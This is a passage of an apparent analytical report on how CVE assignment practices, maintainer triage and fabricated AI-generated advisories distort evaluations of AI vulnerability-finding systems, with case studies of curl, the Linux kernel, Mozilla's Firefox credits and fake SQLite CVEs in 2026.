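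Slow queues also leave reports without a verdict, at least for a while. Respondents to the CVE Program's survey described large backlogs and delayed CVEs, and several said the volume of reports was forcing them to fix first and evaluate later. Users then get the fix before the evaluator has a verdict to record.

Suppose an AI system has sent 50 reports, and after two months the maintainers have accepted 10, rejected 20 and left 20 undecided. They have accepted 33% of the decided reports, or 20% of all reports, and the final acceptance rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The undecided reports may also differ from the decided ones. If good reports take longer to assess, as they do at curl, the early verdicts will include a disproportionate share of bad ones.

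Duplicate reports were a smaller problem when each finder worked by hand. Now several people run the same tools on the same code, and curl receives detailed reports of flaws it already knows about. Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom described a similar problem at the CVE Program's forum, saying that organisations may find a vulnerability internally and then have outsiders report it months later.

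If five people independently report the same real vulnerability, the maintainers confirm one report and close four as duplicates. All five reporters were right, but the confirmed-vulnerability rate is 20%. As more people use the same tools, the rate can fall even while the tools become more accurate, so rates from different years aren't comparable unless someone removes the duplicates. An evaluator measuring an AI system's accuracy should count a duplicate of a confirmed vulnerability as a correct finding, though not as a new discovery. Bachmeyer argues that duplicates suggest a flaw is easy to find and that attackers may already know of it.

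Overwork may also make verdicts less reliable. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* (May 2026) that he spends almost all his days on security reports, that his wife has raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and that he worries about his teammates. Respondents to the CVE Program's survey reported burnout and said they could no longer give each report proper attention. Neither source has data on whether tired triagers make more mistakes, but they probably do. A hurried triager could dismiss a real flaw, or accept a false but polished report without running its reproducer.

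### A month without verdicts

In June, Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the curl team would not handle vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. The HackerOne form would close, and the team would ignore emailed reports. People could still report ordinary bugs on GitHub, and customers with paid support contracts would still get full service.

Before the break, somebody told Stenberg that the rules for CNAs require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. He replied that the team could ignore the rules, and that the organisation that supervises curl's CNA could assign identifiers in an emergency, which it never had to do. One report reached Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

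curl's break left July without verdicts, so a chart of its confirmed vulnerabilities would dip that month regardless of how many flaws people or AI systems were finding. Stenberg is also on the security teams of some other projects that took no break, and reports to those projects didn't really slow down.

The curl team expected a backlog of reports in August, with many duplicates. Stenberg (2026) wrote in the 8 August issue of *Daniel's week* that the first report arrived 30 minutes after the form reopened, but only seven came in that week, and the team confirmed one as a LOW vulnerability. Stenberg's August emails (2026) show that intake was still low in the middle of the month, when the team also received a new slop report and banned its sender. Some people who found flaws in July may have waited longer than expected to report them, and other people may have given up or never started looking.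 If an AI company planned to submit its findings to curl in July and then dropped the plan, the maintainers will never give a verdict on those findings.

### A higher bar for LOW

By October, curl was again receiving a large number of reports, and this time the maintainers also decided to gradually raise the requirements for a LOW vulnerability and treat more of the improbable cases as ordinary bugs. Most of curl's vulnerabilities are minor, and the project has published only three rated HIGH since 2021, so changing the requirements for LOW affects many reports.

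Stenberg's reason is that AI systems keep trying strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens. Often no real application would use the combination, or the misbehaviour occurs every time, so a developer would notice it at once. Publishing such a vulnerability protects nobody. The team discussed dismissing every report of LOW severity, but decided against it because a reporter can appeal and get a CVE from someone else.

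Stenberg also says that the project doesn't have enough people to handle an endless stream of reports. The new standard is therefore partly a judgement about harm and partly a way to save labour, and readers can't tell from a verdict of NONE which of the two decided a borderline case. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* invites outsiders to check the team's verdicts, partly to help keep the project honest.

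Maintainers may change their minds about what they promise about their software, so a rejection under the new standard can be correct even if the old one would have led to acceptance. But figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. An AI system that reported the same mix of flaws in March and in November would have a lower confirmed-vulnerability rate in November without having become any worse.

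Evaluators can partly correct for a stricter standard by adding confirmed vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs together, because the stricter standard moves reports from the first group to the second without changing the total. Earlier in 2026, about 15% of curl's reports were vulnerabilities and about 43% were ordinary bugs, so roughly 58% described a real problem. For the OSS Scanner batch in November, the total was 91%. The stricter standard can't explain that difference. However, the total doesn't penalize a system that calls every bug a vulnerability.

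### Forms, reproducers and filters

Stenberg tried several ways to keep slop out before ending the bounty. One was a new field on the submission form where reporters had to say whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used it. Banning reporters achieved little because they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them helped somewhat, but not enough.

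Many maintainers now ask for a reproducer. Requiring one would have stopped the false reports to Little CMS, or at least forced the senders to try to trigger a flaw that wasn't there. The requirement only works if someone runs the reproducer, because a false report can include one too, as the fake HTTP/3 report did with its proof of concept. The OSS Scanner findings all had reproducers, and nearly all described real problems. That is encouraging, though the AI models had also improved since 2025, and the scanner still presented ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities despite the reproducers.

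Maintainers also want shorter reports. Stenberg (2025), in the 27 December issue of *Daniel's week*, mentions one of 736 lines. At the CVE Program's forum, Stig Palmquist of the Comprehensive Perl Archive Network said that the length of AI-generated reports can make real findings harder to assess. In his guide for reporters, Stenberg asks for a human-written opening paragraph that explains the problem and the harm it does in a few sentences. A reporter who can't write that paragraph doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it. The idea is sensible, but Stenberg gives no figures on whether it has improved the reports. People who lied on the form about using AI could also let an AI write the paragraph.

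A research team at the University of California, Irvine, is developing a filter called MINT that would check reports before a maintainer reads them. Jessy Ayala presented it at the CVE Program's forum. MINT first checks whether the files and functions a report mentions exist in the project. It then uses the project's security policy to assess the report's quality and severity, and writes a summary for a maintainer, who decides.

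The first check would have caught the HTTP/3 report, because the function it cited didn't exist, but not the reports to Little CMS, which pointed to real code with a misleading comment. To catch those, MINT would have to determine that an earlier check in the code makes it safe, which the reporters' own tools apparently failed to do. The forum's notes describe MINT as still in development and give no results.

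Bachmeyer objects to automatic filters in general because a real flaw stays in the software if a filter wrongly discards the report of it, and because the model doing the filtering may be the same one that invented the false reports. Judging by GPT-5's errors in the test by Zheng and colleagues, a project that used such a filter to delete reports would lose reports of some real vulnerabilities and still have most of the invalid ones to read. Partly for this reason, MINT's designers leave the decision to a human, but a maintainer with 30 other reports waiting may not look closely at one that the summary describes as weak. Someone would have to read a sample of the reports a filter marked down to estimate how many real flaws it missed.

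## How CVE identifiers are assigned, refused and disputed

curl's maintainers assign CVE identifiers to their own flaws, but for other software the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may be an organisation that has never worked on the code. CNAs also count flaws in different ways, so two AI systems with equally good findings can end up with very different numbers of CVEs.

### Who may assign an identifier

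At the start of 2026 there were nearly 500 CNAs, according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). A Root supervises a group of CNAs, and a Top-Level Root supervises Roots. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs one of these hierarchies. It is also a CNA of last resort, which can assign identifiers when no other CNA covers the software.

Under the CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, the CNA with the most suitable scope, usually the software's maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't reply within 72 hours, it loses that first chance, and a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must get another CNA to assign an identifier within another 72 hours. The first CNA's 72-hour limit is probably the deadline that somebody mentioned to Stenberg before curl's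 break in July.

If a software maker isn't a CNA, MITRE prefers the maker to request the identifier, but it accepts a request from the finder if the maker is unwilling or can't be reached. The finder has to identify the affected software, categorise the flaw, and declare a good-faith belief that it is new and valid. MITRE then checks, as far as is practical, whether there is reasonable evidence for the flaw. Most of these flaws are in software with few users, and MITRE would rather cover many of them than study each in depth. An identifier from MITRE may therefore involve less scrutiny than one from maintainers who know the code.

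AI has made assigning CVE identifiers harder. At the CVE Program's July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the identifier. A CNA of last resort may then have to decide with incomplete technical information.

A CNA that looks for vulnerabilities can assign CVE identifiers to flaws it discovers if no other CNA covers the product. A company that sells an AI system could therefore become a CNA and issue identifiers for its system's findings. It should try to notify the software's maker, but it doesn't need the maker's agreement. An evaluator who wants an outside opinion on a finding has to check which CNA issued the identifier.

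### What counts as one vulnerability

The CNA first has to decide whether a vulnerability exists. The official definition includes both exploitable weaknesses and conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The CNA needs reasonable evidence but not proof. If it can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem under one name. If a supplier says that its product has a vulnerability, the CNA should agree, but there is no equivalent rule for a supplier's denial.

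This preference for assigning identifiers suits a naming system, but doubtful findings can receive them too, so a CVE record is weaker evidence than it may appear.

The CNA then decides how many identifiers to assign, mainly by asking whether developers could fix one flaw without fixing the other. Suppose a program for shrinking photographs fails to check the image's height in one function and its colour table in another. Developers could fix either mistake alone, so each should get its own identifier. But if a miscalculated height makes the program write outside its memory, the miscalculation and the bad write are one vulnerability. A CNA that can't tell whether two flaws are separate should assign one identifier.

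When a flaw affects several programs, the number of identifiers depends on whether they share the faulty code. Ten programs that contain the same faulty code share one identifier, but if ten teams made the same mistake in code they wrote themselves, each program should get its own. If the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) doesn't know whether the programs share code, it should assign separate identifiers.

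An AI system that correctly reports ten products as vulnerable could receive only one CVE if they all share the same faulty library, while a system that finds ten unrelated flaws in a single product could receive ten.

### Disputed and rejected records

Anyone can dispute a CNA's decision. Under the dispute policy of the CVE Program (2022), the complaint goes first to the CNA, which has three business days to acknowledge it and normally five more to decide. The complainant can then appeal to the Root, the Top-Level Root and finally the Council of Roots, which chooses which cases to hear.

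A CNA can reject a published record if it finds that no vulnerability exists or that the record duplicates another. If a disagreement over a record continues, the record can stay in the catalogue with a DISPUTED tag and an explanation.

Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, counted these outcomes for runZero on 7 January 2026:

| Year in the identifier | All records | Rejected before publication | Rejected after publication | Tagged as disputed |
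|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 517 | 86 | 126 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 547 | 190 | 105 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 1,545 | 103 | 120 |

In each year, CNAs withdrew fewer than one in 200 records after publication. Beardsley suggests that most CVEs may be basically fine, or that disputing one may be so much trouble that few people bother. The counts fit either explanation. CNAs have sometimes published records for flaws that didn't exist, and people had had little time to complain about the records from 2025.

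The table leaves out cases where a CNA wrongly refuses to assign an identifier to a real vulnerability. These refusals leave no record to dispute or reject, so evaluators can find them only if the reporter or the CNA makes them public, as curl did in 2026.

### curl's leading-dot dispute

curl became a CNA about two years before the dispute, and Stenberg welcomed the end of bogus CVEs issued by outsiders. By the time he wrote *a CVE dispute* (2026), the project had published 57 vulnerabilities as a CNA, and a reporter had challenged one of its refusals for the first time.

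The report was about how curl checks a website's certificate, which proves the site's identity. A wildcard certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `www.example.com` and `mail.example.com`. It shouldn't cover `.example.com`, which has nothing before the dot, but curl accepted that name too.

Vulners' *curl*, a database entry about the report, traces the fault to how curl looked for the first dot in the hostname. To match `www.example.com` with a certificate for `*.example.com`, curl compared everything from the hostname's first dot onwards with the part of the certificate's name after the asterisk. It didn't check that anything came before the dot, so the hostname `.example.com` matched too.

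curl's maintainers received the report in December 2025, fixed the bug on 8 December and added tests to keep it from returning. They then discussed whether it deserved a CVE, and decided that it didn't. The internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into addresses, doesn't allow a name with a leading dot. Someone would have to supply the address another way, for example by editing a file on the user's computer. The user would then have to connect to that odd name, and the attacker would need to be running a server there with a matching wildcard certificate. The bug also affected only copies of curl built with certain encryption libraries. Stenberg called the risk "lower than LOW".

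Stenberg also thinks curl's maintainers should take into account the work that every CVE creates for other people. curl has around thirty billion installations, and each new CVE makes security teams all over the world investigate and install updates.

The reporter also had a reasonable case. The report's title calls the fault a certificate validation bypass, and curl did accept a certificate that it should have rejected. Checking certificates is an explicit security promise, and the CVE definition includes violations of a security policy. Stenberg, posting as bagder, confirmed that the team hadn't dismissed the report as AI slop. Neither his account nor MITRE's published decision gives the reporter's arguments for the appeal. Stenberg declined to speculate about why the reporter wanted a CVE so much, but someone replied to his post that everyone wants one on their CV.

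MITRE notified curl of the appeal on 10 February 2026. It asked for curl's reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and each time the maintainers gave much the same answer and linked to the same discussion. MITRE upheld the refusal on 24 June.

MITRE's decision adds little to curl's own verdict, and an evaluator shouldn't treat it as a detailed second opinion. In its letter, MITRE mentions reviewing the material from both sides, but the only technical reason it gives is a quote from curl saying that the attack needs a local attacker with privileges.

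Still, curl's refusal seems right, because anyone who can change how a computer looks up names can usually do worse things to its owner. The maintainers also accepted a similar flaw that didn't need such access, CVE-2026-8924, and released a fix on the day of MITRE's decision. As Stenberg describes on daniel.haxx.se, a site visited as `example.co.uk.`, with a dot at the end, could set a cookie that curl would send to other sites under `co.uk`. DNS allows a dot at the end of a name, so the attacker didn't need to change anything on the user's computer.

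The argument about burden is less convincing by itself. It would justify a higher bar for popular software than for obscure software with the same flaw, even though popular software has more users to protect. It works best as a reason to be careful with borderline cases, where a warning would help almost nobody.

### The Linux kernel's broad practice

Linux kernel developers also assign their own identifiers, but far more freely. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the three core members of the kernel's CNA team, explains how they do this in *Linux CVE assignment process* (2026).

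Kernel developers mark about 30 changes a day as bug fixes. The three team members review these separately once they reach a stable release. One reads through the patches, another checks suggestions from language models, and the third combines automatic text searches with manual review. A fix gets a CVE identifier if at least two members vote for it. The team looks for fixes to problems such as memory errors, leaked secrets, ways around security checks and crashes that a user can trigger.

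Some of these would probably not qualify at curl. For example, when the kernel detects certain unexpected conditions, it logs a warning and normally keeps running. A few billion devices use an optional setting that makes the whole system stop instead. The team therefore assigns a CVE whenever developers fix a warning that a user can trigger.

Both projects say they can't know how people use their software. curl's maintainers refuse an identifier if they can't imagine a realistic victim, while the kernel team assigns one because there might be a victim somewhere, and leaves users to work out whether they are affected. The team estimates that only about 10 of the week's 60 or so new CVEs apply to a typical Linux system.

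The kernel's practice has attracted criticism, especially after the team published 432 CVEs on 19 and 20 July 2026. In a discussion of the batch, Peter Gutmann suggested that it might contain one security problem and hundreds of corrected typos. Marcus Meissner, writing for the Linux company SUSE, replied in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026) that large numbers of kernel CVEs weren't new and that SUSE had automated much of the work of handling them.

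Gutmann was exaggerating. The kernel team reviews 30 bug fixes a day, or about 210 a week, and gives identifiers to fewer than a third of them. It excludes performance fixes and bugs that no user can trigger. It also excludes bugs that lose data or damage file systems, which Kroah-Hartman would like to include but believes the CVE definition rules out. However, Gutmann was right that users can't tell which of the 432 matter without examining them, because the team refuses to rate severity.

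The date of a kernel CVE also does not reliably indicate when someone found the flaw. According to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*, Kroah-Hartman said the team was clearing a queue that had built up during six weeks of conferences and holidays.

When assigning CVEs, the kernel team normally starts from a fix instead of a vulnerability report. A bug that an AI system reported as ordinary could receive a CVE weeks later because two reviewers voted for the fix. A kernel CVE is therefore good evidence that developers fixed a real bug, but much weaker evidence that the AI system recognised a vulnerability.

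### Mozilla and the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities

Mozilla sometimes puts many bugs under one CVE identifier, which matters for one of the best-known results in AI vulnerability finding. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* counted more than 40 CVE records for Firefox 150, far fewer than the 271 vulnerabilities in its title. Only three credited Claude, the model family that includes Mythos: CVE-2026-6746, CVE-2026-6757 and CVE-2026-6758. In its security advisory for Firefox 150, Mozilla (2026) credits seven people using Claude with the first, a high-impact flaw in which the browser kept using memory it had already released. Other records in the advisory credit outside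 researchers without mentioning AI.

If each of the three records covers one of the 271 vulnerabilities, the other 268 have no separate record that credits Claude. Some of them probably fall under records such as NVD's *CVE-2026-6785* (2026), which covers an unspecified number of "memory safety bugs" in Firefox and the email program Thunderbird. According to the record's description, some of the bugs showed signs of memory corruption, and Mozilla presumes an attacker could have exploited some of them with enough effort.

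SecurityWeek offers another explanation, that many of the 271 were probably less severe. Both explanations may be partly right. The credits don't show how many of the 268 belong to group records and how many have no identifier, so nobody can use them to match each of the 271 to a CVE record.

When Mozilla groups memory bugs under one CVE identifier, it doesn't have to work out which of them an attacker could really use. The CVE Program recommends separate identifiers for flaws that developers can fix separately, but it leaves much to the CNA's judgement. The severity ratings also apply to the whole group. CISA added one set of CVSS ratings and three types of memory error to CVE-2026-6785, so an evaluator can't use those ratings for any particular bug.

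Mozilla counted 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos found in Firefox, while CVE records credit Claude with three. The CVE figure mainly reflects how Mozilla organises its records. Mozilla's count is a better guide to how much the model contributed, because it comes from the people who fixed the code. But Mozilla was working with Anthropic on the project, and its count doesn't show that an attacker could have exploited each of the 271.

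### Fixes without an identifier

Software makers can also fix a vulnerability without assigning an identifier. Fort says OpenSSL's maintainers sometimes do this, and the CVE rules allow it. A CNA must not assign an identifier to a vulnerability it doesn't intend to disclose, unless the vulnerability is already public or somebody else is expected to disclose it. A company that finds a vulnerability in its own product and fixes it without disclosing it may therefore add nothing to the catalogue.

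A fix may get no CVE identifier because nobody notices that it matters for security. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* warns users that the team that assigns identifiers will miss some fixes, and advises them to install every update instead of picking only the changes with identifiers.

AI systems may also find flaws before software is released. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE Program's forum that AI tools were finding vulnerabilities in code that wasn't yet in production. Such a flaw shouldn't receive a CVE if the product was never publicly available. Finding it before release is better for users, but the discovery wouldn't count in an evaluation based on CVEs.

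Developers can also remove a whole class of flaws at once. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes several reports of attacks that escaped Firefox's sandbox, which is meant to contain a compromised web page, by tampering with objects that other code relied on. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of fixing each problem individually. When it later examined the AI models' logs, it found many attempts at the same kind of escape, which the change had blocked. CVE counts do not include the vulnerabilities that this change prevented.

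A missing identifier is therefore weak evidence against a finding. Evaluators can look for a fix instead, which at least shows that developers thought the problem was worth correcting. But developers also fix ordinary bugs, and according to the CVE Program's dispute policy, a patch doesn't prove there was a vulnerability.

### When another authority assigns the identifier

A CNA's refusal isn't always final. At its meeting on 7 January 2026, the CVE Board (2026) discussed a case in which a software maker didn't initially regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. Another CNA sided with the researcher, appealed to MITRE and eventually published the CVE record itself. The minutes don't name the organisations or record whether the maker changed its mind.

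MITRE can also assign an identifier itself after a successful appeal. It says this is common with CNAs that have a "bug bar" and assign identifiers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. curl's "lower than LOW" category is similar, although MITRE sided with curl in the dispute over the leading dot. Red Hat, which supervises other CNAs as a Root, also lists refusing to assign an identifier to a vulnerability as possible grounds for complaint.

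Since August 2026, a CNA's reason for refusing to assign an identifier has mattered more. Under the old rules, any refusal involving an undisclosed flaw led to the dispute process. In *Separating vulnerability determination from first refusal*, zmanion proposed treating refusals differently depending on whether the CNA agrees that a vulnerability exists, and the new rules do so. If the CNA says there is no vulnerability, the requester still has to go through a dispute. If it agrees that there is one but declines to assign an identifier, another CNA with a suitable scope can assign one without a dispute, or ask a CNA of last resort to do it. A project that admits a flaw is real but calls it trivial therefore has less control over whether the flaw gets an identifier.

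This possibility puts pressure on maintainers with strict standards, and it is why curl's team decided against dismissing every LOW vulnerability. The kernel team instead tells users not to treat CVE identifiers as valid if outsiders assign them to supported kernel versions.

Appeals can correct a maintainer's mistake, which is useful if the maintainer is overworked or doesn't want to admit a fault. But they also favour reporters willing to spend months on a case. A company that advertises its AI system by its number of CVEs has more reason to persist than a volunteer who has already seen the bug fixed. Some differences in CVE counts may therefore come from persistence.

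### The same ten findings under three practices

In a hypothetical example, an AI system reports ten real bugs in a program, and the maintainers fix each one separately. Three CNAs then decide how many identifiers to assign.

The narrow CNA, which resembles curl, assigns CVE identifiers only to flaws that are reasonably likely to hurt someone. The broad CNA, which resembles the Linux kernel team, assigns one to every fix that might matter for security. The grouping CNA, based on Mozilla's use of shared records, puts all memory errors under one identifier and gives other serious flaws their own. This simplifies Mozilla's practice, which also gives some memory errors separate records.

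| Findings | Narrow CNA | Broad CNA | Grouping CNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 memory errors that a hostile server can easily exploit | 2 | 2 | 1, shared by all 5 memory errors |
| 3 memory errors that need very unlikely conditions | 0 | 3 | Included in the shared record |
| 1 password sent to the wrong server | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 failed check that lets a server stop the program | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 slow memory leak | 0 | 1 | 0 |
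| 1 bug that damages saved files | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 bug that makes the program slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **CVE records** | **3** | **8** | **2** |
| **Findings covered by a record** | **3** | **8** | **6** |

The AI system's work is the same in all three columns, but it results in two, three or eight CVEs depending on the CNA. The grouping CNA issues the fewest records, yet they cover twice as many findings as the narrow CNA's, so an evaluator who counts only records would rank these two results in the wrong order.

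The number of identifiers can also depend on how developers group their fixes. If they had corrected the three unlikely memory errors in a single change, the broad CNA would have issued six identifiers instead of eight, because it assigns one per fix. The other two counts would have stayed the same.

If evaluators can find out which bugs each record includes, they can remove the effect of grouping by counting the findings each record covers. The results would still range from three to eight, because the CNAs disagree about which bugs are vulnerabilities. To compare two AI systems fairly by their CVEs, an evaluator would need to test them on software covered by the same CNA, during a period when that CNA's standards didn't change.

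## How invented vulnerabilities received CVE records

CNAs disagree about which bugs count as vulnerabilities, but the bugs usually exist. In July 2026, however, MITRE published CVE records for flaws that someone had made up, apparently with a language model. For a few days, an evaluator who scored a system by its CVEs would have counted these made-up flaws as successes.

### Fifty-five advisories from one account

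The security company JFrog investigated the records within days. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slops* (Berger, 2026) traces them to a new GitHub account that had published 55 vulnerability advisories. Many were about SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside most phones and web browsers. Others were about libraw, which reads cameras' raw image files, and ESP32-audioI2S, an audio library for small circuit boards (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*). Berger concluded that 54 of the 55 advisories were entirely made up. The other described a real bug, but its CVE record included unverified details.

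Berger describes how JFrog's researchers tested six SQLite advisories that alleged a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The researchers compared each claim with the source code of the SQLite version it named. They also built the software in an isolated environment and ran the reproducers with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects misuse of memory.

| Record | CVSS score | Problem with the claim | Result of the reproducer |
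|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Cites lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines | SQLite couldn't parse the data |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | Blames a function missing from that version | SQLite couldn't parse the data |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | Cites two lines that have nothing to do with the alleged flaw | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | Blames a function missing from that version | Ran normally |
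| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | Mentions a fix in a release that didn't change the file | Invalid command, never ran |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | Gives a function the wrong number of inputs | Ran normally |

This is strong evidence against the six advisories but weaker evidence against the other 49, because Berger doesn't explain how JFrog checked them. But others were reaching the same conclusion. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, SQLite's lead developer, Richard Hipp (2026), wrote that a random sample of the SQLite records had not turned up a valid one. The Linux company SUSE had told Hipp that it ran many of them through Claude, which classified them as fabricated.

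Two of Berger's other arguments are less convincing. The first is that a detector of AI-written text flagged the advisories, but AI systems also write reports about real flaws. The second is that the records weren't on SQLite's own vulnerability page, which Berger calls a gold standard. SQLite's developers say on that page that they don't track CVEs and often hear of them long after fixing the bug, so a missing entry in the first week is weak evidence that a flaw was invented.

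A wrong version number doesn't prove fabrication either, since a careless reporter could attach one to a real flaw. Petr Khartskhaev, who maintains SQLite for Fedora Linux, considered this possibility in *Bug 2507902* (Nair, 2026), a ticket about another record from the same account. The line numbers in the advisory matched a much newer version, so Khartskhaev read that code too. The function returned immediately after releasing memory in every case, so it couldn't use the memory again. The reproducer didn't work, and Khartskhaev closed the ticket less than five hours after Red Hat opened it.

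### How CVE-2026-51302 spread

The public record for CVE-2026-51302 doesn't name the person who requested it, and Berger says that MITRE's request form involves no real identity check. MITRE reserved the identifier on 7 June, before any details were public, and published the record on 27 July. The vendor, product and version fields all contain "n/a" in the copy at Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026).

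According to *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues, 2025), MITRE requires a public reference describing the flaw before it publishes a record, but requires nothing from the vendor. The GitHub account's own advisory met that requirement. It alleged that the function `exprComputeOperands` in SQLite 3.41 kept using some temporary storage after SQLite had released it, and that an attacker could therefore run their own code by sending the database a malicious command.

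Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux that includes SQLite, imported this description into *Bug 2507543 (CVE-2026-51302)* (2026) the same day. On 28 July the CVE record gained a CVSS score of 9.8. Berger writes that the NVD flagged the SQLite records as critical and that CISA agreed. In the change history at OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), the 9.8 appears alongside ratings in a format that CISA uses, so it probably came from CISA. One of those ratings indicates that a proof of concept exists, which was true, although the proof of concept had no effect on SQLite. The NVD's data also came to list SQLite 3.41.0 as the affected product.

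Red Hat had rated the flaw 10.0 by the early hours of 29 July. Its reasoning survives in a copy kept by the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026). Red Hat rated the flaw critical because an attacker could run code remotely without a complex method or any action by a user. The 10.0 rating differs from the 9.8 rating only in scope. Red Hat assumed that the damage would spread beyond SQLite to other components, which raised the score to the maximum.

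When Berger looked again on 30 July, Red Hat had lowered the score to 7.6. Neither Berger nor Red Hat's public ticket gives a reason. Red Hat was still presenting the flaw to customers as real and had changed only its severity.

SQLite's history contradicts the claim. Its developers added `exprComputeOperands`, the function that supposedly made version 3.41 vulnerable, in mid-2025. That was more than two years after they had released the next version, 3.42.0, in May 2023. The other function in the advisory puts the numbers of used storage slots back on a list so that SQLite can reuse them. It doesn't release any memory, so there was no released memory to misuse.

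### Who could have checked

Anyone could have disproved CVE-2026-51302 by searching the source code of version 3.41 for the function's name. MINT, the experimental filter for maintainers, starts with this kind of check. Such a check would have caught three of the six records JFrog tested, because those three cited functions or lines that didn't exist. Running the reproducers would have raised doubts about all six.

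MITRE had the best opportunity to catch the invented vulnerabilities, since it decided whether to publish the records. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains that MITRE and most other CNAs that assign identifiers for other people's code work on an "honor system", trusting requesters to have verified their claims because the CNAs often lack the money, software or technical details to check. MITRE may have lacked the money to check the SQLite claims, but it could have downloaded the source code for free.

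MITRE could also have asked SQLite's developers. A user on the SQLite forum believed the CNA rules required this, and Hipp replied that MITRE had not tried to contact them.

The organizations that later added to the record didn't have to reproduce the flaw first. Berger describes the NVD's analysts as a safety net that failed in February 2024, when NIST paused detailed analysis because it had too many records. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days* puts the backlog at more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. But CISA, the NVD and Red Hat all processed CVE-2026-51302 within three days, apparently adding scores and product names without testing the description, so a shortage of staff doesn't fully explain what happened to it.

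Fedora's packagers must find out whether a flaw affects their package before they start on an update. Red Hat's security team opens tickets for them, either automatically or on a best-effort basis. After such a check, Khartskhaev called two of the records "completely bogus" on Red Hat's bug tracker on 28 July. About eleven hours later, Red Hat's severity score of 10.0 for CVE-2026-51302 reached the Dutch database.

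### Rejected and disputed records in the data

MITRE rejected CVE-2026-51302 on 31 July, four days after publishing it, and Coopersmith wrote that it seemed to have rejected the whole batch. Hipp had publicly called the records fake on 29 July, but according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-51294*, MITRE published another the next day. Hipp thinks MITRE rejected the records because outsiders complained, since in his experience it ignores SQLite's developers.

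The CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags* lists three states for a CVE record: reserved, published and rejected. Rejected records stay in the catalogue and in downloads of its data, so a script that counts identifiers without checking their state will include them. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026) shows a record in the `REJECTED` state. Its description has been replaced by a warning not to use the record, because further investigation found no security issue. The NVD's version no longer has any scores or references.

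"Disputed" is a tag on a published record, so a script that removes only rejected records will keep the disputed ones, along with their descriptions and scores. The tag can be temporary or permanent. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, a CNA of last resort may publish a record with the tag already on it if the evidence doesn't prove that a vulnerability exists. Most disputed records are never withdrawn. For 2025, runZero counted 18 rejections after a dispute, far fewer than the records that still had the tag. Evaluators should report disputed CVEs separately, because the tag alone doesn't show who is right.

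The downloaded data contains only the current version of each record, so runZero had to search the change history of the CVE Program's repository to find out which records had once been public. An evaluator should note the date of the download, because the same list of identifiers could score differently on 30 July and 1 August.

Other databases were slower to correct their copies. SUSE's data still rated CVE-2026-51304 "important" on 1 August. OpenCVE's page for CVE-2026-51302 kept the 10.0 score next to the notice that MITRE had withdrawn the record. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51304* says that SQLite's developers call the flaw fictitious, but its description still begins "A flaw was found in sqlite".

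SQLite's vulnerability page now lists the six records that JFrog tested. Voss reports in *Six Bugs That Never Existed* that the developers describe them there as unreproducible and apparently hallucinated by AI. A script that treated every CVE on the vendor's page as confirmed would now accept all six.

### How common false records are

No one seems to have measured how many CVE records describe invented flaws. The 54 fabrications came from a single account that JFrog investigated because it looked suspicious, so they cannot be used to estimate the rate for the whole catalogue.

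runZero's figures cover withdrawn records, so they include a record only after somebody has noticed a problem with it. Security analysts noticed the SQLite records quickly because so many products contain SQLite, but an invented flaw in a little-used program could stay in the catalogue for years.

jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) compares the more than 48,000 CVEs published in 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities that a commercial database, VulnDB, tracked in the same period. It concludes that at least 4,000 of the CVEs don't represent distinct vulnerabilities. But the gap has several causes, and one is that CNAs published records in 2025 for flaws that had become public in other years.

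*Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database* (2026) covers CVEs for programs that run on blockchains. Its dataset marks six of 497 matched records, or 1.2%, as refuted. The researchers didn't test whether the remaining flaws were real, so 1.2% isn't an error rate.

### Who assigned the identifier

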